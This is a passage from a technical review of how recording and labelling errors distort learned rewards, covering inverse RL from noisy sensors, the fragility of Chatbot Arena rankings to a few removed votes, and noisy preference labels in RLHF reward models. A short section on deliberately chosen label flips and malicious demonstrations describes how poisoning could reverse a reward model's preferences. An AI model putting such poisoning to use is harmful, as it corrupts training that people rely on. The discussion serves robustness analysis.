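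*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) describes teaching a robot arm to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person doing the job. The model has 144 situations, each combining the positions of the onion and the hand with the onion's apparent quality. Passers-by blocked the camera about four times per recording, and Suresh and Doshi estimated that the image software was wrong about 30% of the time. Their method maximises the summed likelihood directly instead of alternating between guessing and refitting.

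They then had the arm sort 50 artificial onions with each of two learned policies. The policy learned with the new method binned 25 onions, including 23 of the 30 blemished ones. The policy learned with an earlier EM method binned 26, including 16 of the 25 blemished ones. Each policy sorted only one batch, and the batches evidently differed. Suresh and Doshi gave both methods the same sensor model, so the test compares two ways of computing the answer and does not show what happens if the 30% is wrong.

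More recent robots learn from video without a predefined list of situations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot learned to pick up and place objects with 82% success in under 40 minutes. Copying the demonstrations directly reached 12% with the same amount of data, even though that method also received the demonstrated actions. Because the robot learns its own representation of what it observes, an analyst has no table of misreading rates to adjust, but could test the learned reward's sensitivity by blurring or blocking parts of the video and training again.

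### Varying the sensor model

All of these corrections can fail if the error model is wrong. In the two-road example, the analyst might know only that 705 points lie nearer to the main road and have to assume how large the GPS error is.

| Assumed standard deviation | Chance of a point nearer the wrong road | Estimated share on main road | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0% | 70.5% | 0.87 |
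| 7 metres | 7.7% | 74% | 1.06 |
| 10 metres (true value) | 15.9% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 15 metres | 25% | 91% | about 2.4 |
| 19 metres or more | 30% or more | 100% | unbounded |

The 7-metre row corresponds to the receiver that was accurate to 10 metres for 63% of points, if its errors were normal and equal in every direction. Suppose the target conclusion is that roadworks that reduce reward by 2 units would move most drivers onto the side street, which holds if the gap is below 2. The tipping point is then an assumed standard deviation of about 13.6 metres. The analyst could narrow the range of plausible standard deviations by keeping each point's distance from the roads, because larger errors would leave more points well outside both.

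The assumption that errors are independent can matter even more. Suppose a signal reflected off a building shifts ten successive points by the same amount, so that all of them lie 12 metres from the main road and 8 metres from the side street. Using one of these points, the analyst would calculate a 73% chance that the driver was on the main road. Treating all ten as independent evidence would lower that to about 7%, although the other nine points add no information.

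Assuming too low an error rate would also mislead the onion-sorting robot. If the camera misjudges 30% of onions and the sorter bins only blemished ones, 30% of the binned onions look good on camera. A robot that assumes a 10% error rate would still conclude that 25% of them were good, and would learn that throwing away good onions is acceptable.

None of these studies held the recordings fixed and varied the assumed sensor errors over a plausible range to see whether conclusions about the reward changed. Oyama and Hato (2017), in *Structural estimation for route choice models considering link specificity*, came closest. They estimated a separate GPS error for each street, and alternated between matching the GPS points to streets and refitting the reward until the results were consistent, much as the employment study estimated misreporting and decisions together. In a simulation, this reduced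 the total error in the reward weights from 3.643 to 1.244. With 30 real walking trips in Matsuyama, Japan, travel time seemed to matter when they matched the points only once. After repeated matching, it was no longer statistically significant, and the clearest preference was for covered arcades. Thirty trips are too few to show that pedestrians don't care about time, but the result shows that a conclusion about preferences can depend on how the analyst models the sensor.

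Newman and colleagues compared two measurement models on one simulated car trip, chosen because its GPS points were especially poor. One model used only distances from the roads, and the other also used the timing of the points. With parallel roads 10 metres apart, neither model ranked the true route first. At 15 and 20 metres, only the model with timing did. Newman and colleagues did not go on to estimate a reward. Karlström and colleagues, Shahryari and Doshi, and Suresh and Doshi varied the amount of error in their simulations but report no test in which the amount assumed in the method was wrong. Shahryari and Doshi also compared learning with and without sound, but that changes how much the robot can observe, not whether its sensor model is right.

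To find a plausible range for the errors, an analyst has to test the sensor under the conditions in which it collected the data. *Offline Map Matching Based on Localization Error Distribution Modeling* (2025) fits a separate GPS error distribution to each part of a city, and in one example this corrects a route that a method with a fixed search radius got wrong. A single error figure for the whole city may therefore be too crude. An analyst could drive known routes through narrow streets, open roads and tunnels and measure the errors and gaps in each. For the onion camera, someone could inspect a few hundred onions by hand and count the software's mistakes separately for good and blemished ones.

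## Removing a few votes from a language model ranking

Votes on language models' answers come from anonymous website visitors, so nobody can go back and ask which button a voter meant to press. Even without outside evidence of how many votes are wrong, an analyst can measure how much a conclusion depends on a few of them.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) that it was replacing its running Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, with the Bradley–Terry model, which gave more stable scores. The site counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

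A language model's Bradley–Terry score is a learned reward that represents how much voters value the model's answers, averaged over the questions they asked. RLHF reward models use the same formula but score each answer separately, while the ranking gives all of a model's answers the same score. The target conclusion is which model ranks first.

### Finding the influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing a tiny share of the votes would change the top of the ranking. Nobody could try every possibility, because there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000 (MIT News, *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*).

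Huang and colleagues therefore adapted an approximation that *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) had developed for studies in economics. In one of those studies, of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, removing a single household changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive. *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) had already applied the approximation to a ranking of gene sets.

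The method gives each vote $n$ a weight $w_n$, equal to 1 if the vote stays and 0 if it goes. The fitted scores then depend on the weights:

$$\hat r(w)=\arg\max_r\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,\log P(\text{vote }n\mid r)$$

Let $g(w)=\hat r_i(w)-\hat r_j(w)$ be the lead of model $i$ over model $j$. Refitting the scores for every set of weights would take too long, so the method treats the lead as if it changed in a straight line as the weights change:

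$$g(w)\approx g(1)-\sum_{n\ \text{removed}}\psi_n,\qquad\psi_n=\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_n}\right|_{w=1}$$

The slope $\psi_n$ is the *influence* of vote $n$. For a Bradley–Terry model without ties,

$$\psi_n=(e_i-e_j)^\top\Big(\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,x_mx_m^\top\Big)^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

Here $x_n$ has a 1 for one of the two competing models, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if the model marked 1 won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the fitted probability that it would win. The vector $e_i-e_j$ selects model $i$'s lead over model $j$. One model's score is fixed at zero. The last factor, $y_n-p_n$, measures how surprising the vote was, and the matrix accounts for how many other votes inform the same scores.

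The formula that Huang and colleagues print includes a factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$ that does not belong in this derivative. If their program includes it too, the program would understate the influence of surprising votes and might miss smaller sets of votes whose removal changes the ranking.

To test whether a small removal can change the top $k$ models, the procedure is:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and list every pair with one model inside the top $k$ and one outside.
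2. Take the pair with the closest scores and calculate the influence of every vote on the lead.
3. Remove the votes that support the lead most, up to a set share such as 1%.
4. Refit the scores exactly without those votes. If the order has reversed, stop, and otherwise go on to the next closest pair.

Huang and colleagues ran this for first place and for the top five on about 50,000 votes, and it took under three minutes on a personal computer.

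In a constructed example with 60 votes, models A and B are never compared with each other, but both are compared with a weaker model, C. A wins 18 of its 20 votes against C, and B wins 35 of its 40. With C's score set to zero, A scores $\ln(18/2)=2.20$ and B scores $\ln(35/5)=1.95$, so A leads by 0.25.

| Vote | Number of votes | Influence of each on A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 18 | +0.056 |
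| C beats A | 2 | −0.500 |
| B beats C | 35 | −0.029 |
| C beats B | 5 | +0.200 |

Removing a vote subtracts its influence, so removing B's losses ends A's lead with the fewest removals. The approximation predicts that A's lead falls to 0.05 without one of them and to −0.15 without two. Exact refitting gives 0.03 and −0.26, so removing two of the 60 votes puts B first. Doing the same by removing A's wins would take five votes. B has so few losses that each one has more influence than one of A's wins.

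If one of B's losses was a misplaced click, correcting it to a win would change the lead by about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for deleting it. Deletion therefore approximates correction well when a strong model loses to a weak one. But between evenly matched models, reversing a vote has about twice the effect of deleting it.

### How many votes it took

Huang and colleagues applied the check to past votes from Chatbot Arena and three related sites: Vision Arena, which covers questions about images; Webdev Arena, which covers web pages built by models; and Search Arena, which covers models that search the web. They also applied it to two sets of sports results and to MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to distinguish models by skills such as mathematics and reasoning.

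| Data | Judge | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
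| Tennis (ATP) | None | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Lower positions on Chatbot Arena could be just as fragile. With human judges, removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

Neither human nor AI judges gave consistently more stable rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the human-judged ranking was slightly more sensitive for the top one, five, ten and twenty, and the AI-judged ranking for the top three. On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was more sensitive at every level tested.

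Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its careful questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because the AI-judged version had no human experts, yet changing its top model required removing a far larger share of votes than on any of the crowdsourced sites. MT-bench also compares only six models, and GPT-4 may have been well ahead of Claude-v1, which replaced it when the votes were removed. Separating these explanations would require expert and ordinary voters to judge the same answers from the same models.

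### The two votes that decided first place

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, lost to a much weaker model. One visitor asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which breaks off mid-word. The other, a student, asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred a list from Stripedhyena-nous-7b that was mostly AI applications with no particular connection to C++.

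The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 originally ranked first. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second and overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview.

Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. It favoured the GPT-4 answer each time, rating the pairs 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 means one answer is clearly better. Broderick told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not been paying attention, or not known which answer was better.

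The votes look odd partly because of how the method chooses them. A loss to a much weaker model has a large influence on the ranking, so a search for influential votes will find surprising ones even in a record without errors. Suppose people truly prefer a strong model's answers to a weak one's 97% of the time, and 1% of clicks are wrong. About a quarter of the strong model's recorded losses would then be misclicks, by the flip-rate formula from the route example, compared with 1% of all votes. The other three quarters of those losses would still be accurate.

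Deleting these two votes would not be a fair way to clean the data, either. GPT-4-1106-preview may have its own unlikely losses to weak models, and the search leaves those in because removing them would increase that model's lead. An auditor could instead collect every loss by either model to a much weaker opponent, hide the models' names, have several people judge the answers again and apply the same rule to both models. The two-vote result shows only that first place depended on those votes.

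The votes whose removal changed a ranking always involved at least one of the two models that swapped places, and none was a tie. Each set of votes may not be the only one that changes the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model does not use the content of the answers. Removing a different loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b, for example, would have had the same influence.

### Close scores and confidence intervals

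When the lead is small, removing a few votes is enough to change which model ranks first. After Huang and colleagues deleted the matches of one of the two leading models, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change first place. After they deleted the matches of the leader's four nearest rivals, they had to remove 63. The top NBA teams are also close, which may explain why removing 17 of more than 100,000 games was enough there.

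An ordinary confidence interval also shows when a lead is small, so it is worth asking what the removal check adds. The two are closely related. Broderick and colleagues show that the influences also determine the standard error:

$$\text{SE}(g)\approx\sqrt{\sum_n\psi_n^2}$$

Removing $m$ votes can therefore change the lead by at most about $\sqrt m$ standard errors, and the change is that large only when those votes have equal influence and all the others have none. Two votes can change the lead by at most about 1.4 standard errors, while a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. So a lead that two votes can overturn is not statistically significant, to the extent that the straight-line approximation holds. The original estimate for the Mexican loans fits this pattern, since it was only about 0.8 standard errors from zero.

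The lead on Chatbot Arena seems to have been far smaller than that limit. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the top-ranked model changed in 23 of those runs. Randomly removing 1% of votes typically shifts a lead by about a tenth of its standard error, so this rate implies a lead of about 0.07 standard errors. The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, and an interval for the difference between them would have shown this without any search for influential votes. On every other dataset, the top-ranked model stayed the same in all 100 runs.

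Huang and colleagues reply that the rankings remain sensitive even after accounting for sampling error. At the time, the site also published ranks based on intervals, in which a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Removing 29 votes was enough to change the group of joint leaders on Chatbot Arena. It took 25 votes on Search Arena and 125 on Vision Arena, in each case less than half a per cent of the total.

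The reply is partly convincing. On all three sites, the change was that another model joined the leaders, which can happen when two intervals that barely missed each other start to overlap. Any sharp cut-off will have some models close to it. A reader learns little from such a change about whether one particular model is better than another.

The removal check is more informative when a lead is statistically significant. If every count in the 60-vote example is multiplied by 100, A still leads by 0.25, but the 95% interval shrinks from [−1.5, 2.0] to [0.08, 0.42], so the lead becomes significant. Removing 112 of the 6,000 votes, or 1.9%, would still reverse it. More votes of the same kind reduce sampling error but barely change the share that must be removed to reverse the lead, because the number of influential votes grows with the total.

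With a large dataset, even a very clear lead can fail the check. If the influences followed a bell curve, removing the worst 1% of 57,477 votes would shift a lead by about six standard errors. A weak lead can pass if the dataset is small. The tennis ranking passed at 1% because changing first place required removing six of its 278 matches. Under the same assumption, the top player's lead was only about 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily have been luck. An analyst should report both the result of the check and the size of the lead in standard errors.

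Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping results that fail the check but being more cautious about applying them to slightly different populations. This advice suits a company choosing a language model, because its questions will differ from those on the website.

For recording errors, the analyst also needs to consider whether errors could plausibly affect the votes whose removal changes the ranking. The 57,477 votes almost certainly include more than two misclicks, but random misclicks would seldom all fall on the most influential votes and favour the same model. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

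### When the check finds nothing

The last step refits the scores exactly, so a reported reversal does not depend on the approximation. First place changed each time Huang and colleagues removed one of the nine sets of votes and matches that the method identified. The number removed is an upper limit on the tipping point, because the method may have missed a smaller set that would also change first place.

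The result is weaker evidence when the approximation predicts no reversal. In the enlarged example, suppose the analyst allows up to 2% of the votes (120) to be removed. The approximation predicts that A would keep a lead of 0.01, but an exact refit puts B ahead by 0.02. An analyst who refits only when the approximation predicts a reversal would wrongly report that the ranking is robust.

The method can also choose the wrong votes, because it adds up influences calculated one vote at a time. Some votes have little effect alone but a large effect together, which statisticians call *masking*. Removing the most influential vote, refitting and repeating can uncover some of these groups, but it takes many more calculations. Huang and colleagues did not try this, because they wanted to show that fragile rankings exist rather than to certify any as safe.

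### What has changed at the platform

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several relevant changes since July 2025, though none of the entries mentions Huang and colleagues' work. In September 2025, Arena began to exclude people with statistically anomalous voting patterns to remove arbitrary votes. This exclusion would not remove an occasional misclick by a careful visitor. In January 2026, Arena started to apply its data filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.

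Some of the changes could increase the influence of single votes. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to votes on pairings that appear less often, so that new models with few votes are treated more fairly. Arena reports that this weighting widened its confidence intervals.

In May 2026 Arena added votes from conversations that began with a single model and then switched to a comparison. It found that these voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and that models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model by the same developer. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates these terms together with the scores. The added terms are a simple error model for systematic mistakes that a search for a few influential votes cannot correct.

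Arena has also changed its ranking to show each model's single rank and its *rank spread*, which Arena defines as the best and worst positions compatible with all the confidence intervals. In an undated snapshot from 2026, Arena listed the leading model at 1526 ± 10 points, from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up at 1522 ± 5, from 20,779. Both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. On the usual Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a four-point lead means that voters would choose the leader's answer about 50.6% of the time. Given these figures, it is more defensible to call the leading model one of the top three than to call it the best.

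Huang and colleagues suggest that platforms could also ask voters how confident they are, filter out uninformative questions and have mediators assess the crowdsourced answers. A confidence rating would help separate careless votes from considered ones, which is impossible with the present record.

Huang and colleagues tested old data, so their counts do not apply to the current ranking. LMArena has released the code that calculates the scores. Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, that it publishes a fraction of the votes. Outsiders can run the check on that fraction, but only Arena can run it on all the votes behind the published ranking.

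## Random and deliberate errors in the training data of learned rewards

Refitting a ranking after removing a few votes is quick, but retraining the neural network behind an RLHF reward model takes much longer. Researchers therefore usually test reward models by introducing many errors at once. They take preference labels they regard as clean, corrupt a known share, retrain the reward model and count how often it picks the better answer in a separate set of clean comparisons. Repeating this at several error rates shows how accuracy changes with the error rate.

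Training data usually contains some wrong labels before a researcher adds any. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong and the researcher flips 10% of all labels at random, 30% will be wrong rather than 35%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They ran their experiments on cleaner data so that they could see the effect of noise across the full range of error rates.

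### When flips change the order

Suppose people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $p$, and each label flips with probability $e$ whichever answer won. The flip-rate formula from the route example can be rearranged as

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Therefore, if there is plenty of data and $e$ is below one half, the fitted score gap between two answers that people compared directly shrinks but keeps its sign.

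Randomly flipped labels can greatly increase the amount of data needed. For close comparisons, the number of labels required grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 25% requires four times as many labels as no flips, and 40% requires 25 times as many. Im and Li derive the same dependence on the flip rate for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They also find that the damage depends on how distinct the two kinds of example are in the network's internal representation. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, with flip rates from zero to 50%. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for the behaviour whose positive and negative examples lay 18.3 units apart than for the one where they lay 5.1 apart. The way accuracy changes with the flip rate on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how it changes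 on another.

Uniform flips can still change the order of two answers that people never compared directly. Suppose A truly scores 4 units above C, B scores 2 above D, and D scores 1.5 above C, so A is half a unit better than B. If people compare only those three pairs and 5% of the labels flip, the fitted gaps are 2.65, 1.68 and 1.30. The fit then places B 2.98 units above C, ahead of A, and collecting more labels will not correct the order. This happens because flips shrink one large gap more than two smaller gaps with nearly the same total. The order stays correct if people compare every pair equally often, because the ranking then follows each answer's share of wins, and flips pull all those shares towards one half by the same factor.

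Flips that depend on the answers can reverse even a direct comparison. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a vote for $i$ appears as a vote for $j$, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite error. As in the employment survey,

$$q=\nu+(1-\mu-\nu)\,p$$

Suppose 60% of visitors prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one, but a badly designed page records 25% of the votes for the short answer as votes for the long one, and 5% of the votes for the long answer as votes for the short one. The short answer's recorded share is 47%, so the reward model ranks the long answer higher, even though only 17% of the labels are wrong. If every vote had the same 17% chance of being flipped, the short answer would still be expected to lead with about 57%.

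### Replacing half the labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran the standard experiment on graded labels. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated how much better one answer was than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. In the reward model, each level corresponds to an interval of the difference between the two answers' scores, and the model learns the interval boundaries together with the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a random share of the labels with levels drawn at random from all seven, retrained the model and tested it on two benchmarks of clean comparisons, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

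| Labels replaced | Labels that differ from the original | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 21% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 64% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 86% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second and third columns follow from the design. One replacement in seven restores the original level, so replacing half the labels makes 43% of them wrong. If the original label favoured one answer, three of the seven possible replacements favour the other, so 21% of such preferences are reversed and another 7% become ties. Among those that still favour one answer, about 23% are reversed. A reader who took "50% corruption" to mean that half the preferences were reversed would greatly overestimate how much error the reward model tolerated.

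A shortage of data may also partly explain the fall from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench. Replacing half the labels halves the average strength of the recorded preferences. By the same reasoning as before, the model would need roughly four times as many labels to compensate, and it had only 8,677.

With 25% of labels replaced, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but averaged almost four points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe its performance as matching the baseline. They report one score per condition without error bars, and some scores vary in ways that the error rate cannot explain. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, for example, the model scored 62% with half the labels replaced and 67% with all of them replaced, even though the fully replaced labels gave it nothing to learn from.

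They also tried moving labels one level up or down. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%. This was a mild test, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. The moves were also equally likely in either direction, so the result is weak evidence about annotators who always lean the same way.

### A third of the labels reversed

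In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, so the true score of every answer was known. They used it to label 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and all 300,000 of them. For each of 128 new questions, each small model picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192, and the large model scored the picks. The best gain a small model achieved grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons.

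Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels at random from a Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them disagree with the true scores. A curve of the same form still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation in the gains, compared with 99% without noise. But they refitted the curve's height and slope each time, so the close fit shows only that the trend kept its shape. The fit would have been just as close if the noise had halved every gain.

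The errors were also mild. In a Bradley–Terry model, the worse answer wins 38% of the time when the true gap is half a unit, but only 5% of the time when it is three units. Most of the wrong labels therefore fell on pairs where a mistake matters little, whereas uniform flips would have reversed a third of even the most obvious comparisons. The small models were also fitting the same kind of randomness that their training method assumes. The experiment resembles a case where judges are inconsistent but their choices are recorded accurately, more than one where consistent judges' choices are recorded wrongly.

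### How many labels are wrong in public datasets

To choose a plausible range of error rates for these experiments, an analyst needs to know how many real labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

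Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so these are rates of disagreement rather than error. A flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the pair is close or that the model is weak. The figure for SHP is especially hard to interpret, because a model that could not predict the votes at all would disagree with about half of them. The format of the data may also matter, because Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from labels on single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. If the conversion marks every winner as good and every loser as bad, a good answer that lost to a better one will look like an error.

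The 39% for HH-RLHF is well above the 25% to 30% that Im and Li cite. An analyst who took 48% as the flip rate for SHP would have to conclude that its labels contain almost no information. The safest use of such figures is to choose which labels to check first.

### Error rates that vary from answer to answer

In *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Pan's group went on to test error rates that depend on the answer. They converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into a label of 1 or 0 for each answer, set aside 5% of the training labels as a clean set, and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on how a model trained on the original labels had scored the answer.

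Their correction applies the two-rate formula to each answer separately. If $r$ is the recorded label of answer $x$, the corrected label is

$$\hat r^{*}(x)=\frac{r-\hat\nu(x)}{1-\hat\mu(x)-\hat\nu(x)}$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the estimated chance that a true 1 appears as 0, and $\hat\nu(x)$ the chance of the reverse. With rates of 30% and 10%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.17. Neither is a sensible label alone, but a truly good answer appears as 1 seven times in ten, so its corrected labels average exactly 1. A truly bad answer's labels average 0. To find the rates, a second network adjusts them until the corrected labels resemble those of similar answers in the clean set. The reward model then trains on a loss function corrected in the same way.

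The table gives $R^2$ on clean test labels, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average label.

| Treatment of errors | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each answer | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate for all labels achieved 54% of the improvement from separate rates on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The single rate was also the same for errors in both directions, so the comparison does not show how much of the remaining gain comes from letting rates vary between answers and how much comes from separating the two kinds of error.

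The clean set can be small. On UltraFeedback, at an error rate of 20%, Pan and colleagues kept $R^2$ above 0.47 with a fifth of the clean set (about 1% of the training labels). The choice of correction also affected the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a language model they trained with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. An AI judge rated 29% of its replies to one set of toxic requests as safe when the reward model was trained without correcting for the errors, and 52% when the correction used separate error rates.

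Im and Li suggest that their guarantee would still hold if each label had its own error rate, with the average rate in place of $e$. That is plausible when the rates don't depend on the content of the answers. Otherwise the average can mislead, because an average of 15% could include a 60% error rate on a quarter of the pairs, which is enough to reverse the preference in those pairs.

### Corrupting one kind of feedback at a time

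An analyst with several kinds of feedback can check one against another. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, learn a single reward $R$ from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop means that a supervisor halts the agent because it is doing badly. Each kind of feedback $D^{(m)}$ has its own behavioural model, and Bayes' rule multiplies them together:

$$p(R\mid D)\;\propto\;p(R)\prod_m p\big(D^{(m)}\mid R\big)$$

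In simulated grid worlds, they made one kind of feedback less reliable than the method assumed, learned the reward, and used it to train a policy. The scores in the table are averages of ten runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a near-optimal policy scores 100.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff world, used alone | Cliff world, all four combined | Sparse world, used alone | Sparse world, all four combined |
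|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | – | 100 → 43 | – | 100 → 50 |

Combining the four types of feedback protected the policy against bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not against a bad demonstration. Corrupting all four types did about as much damage as corrupting the demonstration alone. The method used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops but only one demonstration, so there was no other demonstration to counter a bad one. The model also set the demonstration's reliability too high, so Bayes' rule gave it too much weight.

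Some of the protection may come from the combined method having more feedback in total than any single kind provided. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed in a separate test without corruption, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture in the grid worlds. Combining sources helps most when an error affects only one of them and the others carry the same information. It would help much less if one misunderstanding affected them all, for example if a supervisor who had misread the task gave the ratings, comparisons and stops.

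### Errors that someone chose

Errors do more damage when they are all in the same direction. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people prefer answer A to answer B. Flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves A ahead, by about 540 to 460. Someone who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip only 51, about 5%, to put B ahead.

The same should hold for demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the fitted policy then matches the demonstrations' average feature totals. Mistakes that are unrelated to each other partly cancel in those averages, while malicious demonstrations can all shift the averages in the same direction.

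Im and Li likewise expect a weaker guarantee when an adversary picks the labels, because the analyst must then allow for the worst possible arrangement of errors. The distinction matters even when nobody has a motive to cheat. The errors caused by the badly designed page in the earlier example all favoured long answers, so their effect was closer to an attack than to random flips.

### Which errors to add

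A curve from uniform flips is reassuring only if the real errors are close to uniform. Preference labels give little reason to expect that, since some pairs are harder to judge than others and many known biases favour a particular kind of answer. The uniform curve is still a useful baseline, and an analyst can compare it with other patterns that make the same share of labels wrong:

- errors concentrated on close pairs, as in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues;
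- errors that favour one feature, such as length, fluency or position on the screen;
- errors concentrated in the labels from one annotator, one week or one topic;
- errors chosen to reverse the target conclusion, starting with the most influential labels.

The last pattern gives a tipping point for deliberate errors. An analyst could start with the ranking study's search for influential votes, but would have to retrain a neural network to confirm each result.

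Average accuracy is not enough to judge the outcome. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one level, the RewardBench average barely changed, but the reasoning score rose from 80% to 88%, while safety fell from 90% to 85% and difficult conversations fell from 73% to 69%. With one run per condition, these changes may be due to chance, but the average would hide them either way. If only 2% of the test comparisons bear on the target conclusion, a reward model could get all of them wrong and lose at most two points of accuracy. The analyst should therefore test the target conclusion directly after each retraining and repeat each condition with several random seeds.

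A small audit can show which error patterns are realistic. If an analyst rechecks 400 randomly chosen labels and finds 40 errors, the overall error rate is about 10%. If 30 of those 40 errors favour the longer answer, that is good evidence that the errors are not uniform, because errors equally likely to favour either answer would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

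## What the theorems say about small errors and large reward mistakes

Retraining a reward model on corrupted labels shows how a few chosen patterns of error affect one dataset, whereas a theorem could cover every error below a given size. If the recorded behaviour is nearly right, must the learned reward be nearly right? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a qualified yes in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate mostly answer no in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The two results are compatible because the papers use different assumptions and define a large mistake differently.

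Both papers are about people who do not choose as the analyst's behavioural model assumes. The results are also relevant to recording errors, because the analyst sees only the recorded policy. If the model predicts that 99% of drivers take route A and the log shows 97%, the fitted reward is the same whether the drivers chose differently from the model's prediction or the camera recorded their choices incorrectly.

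### Two distances between rewards

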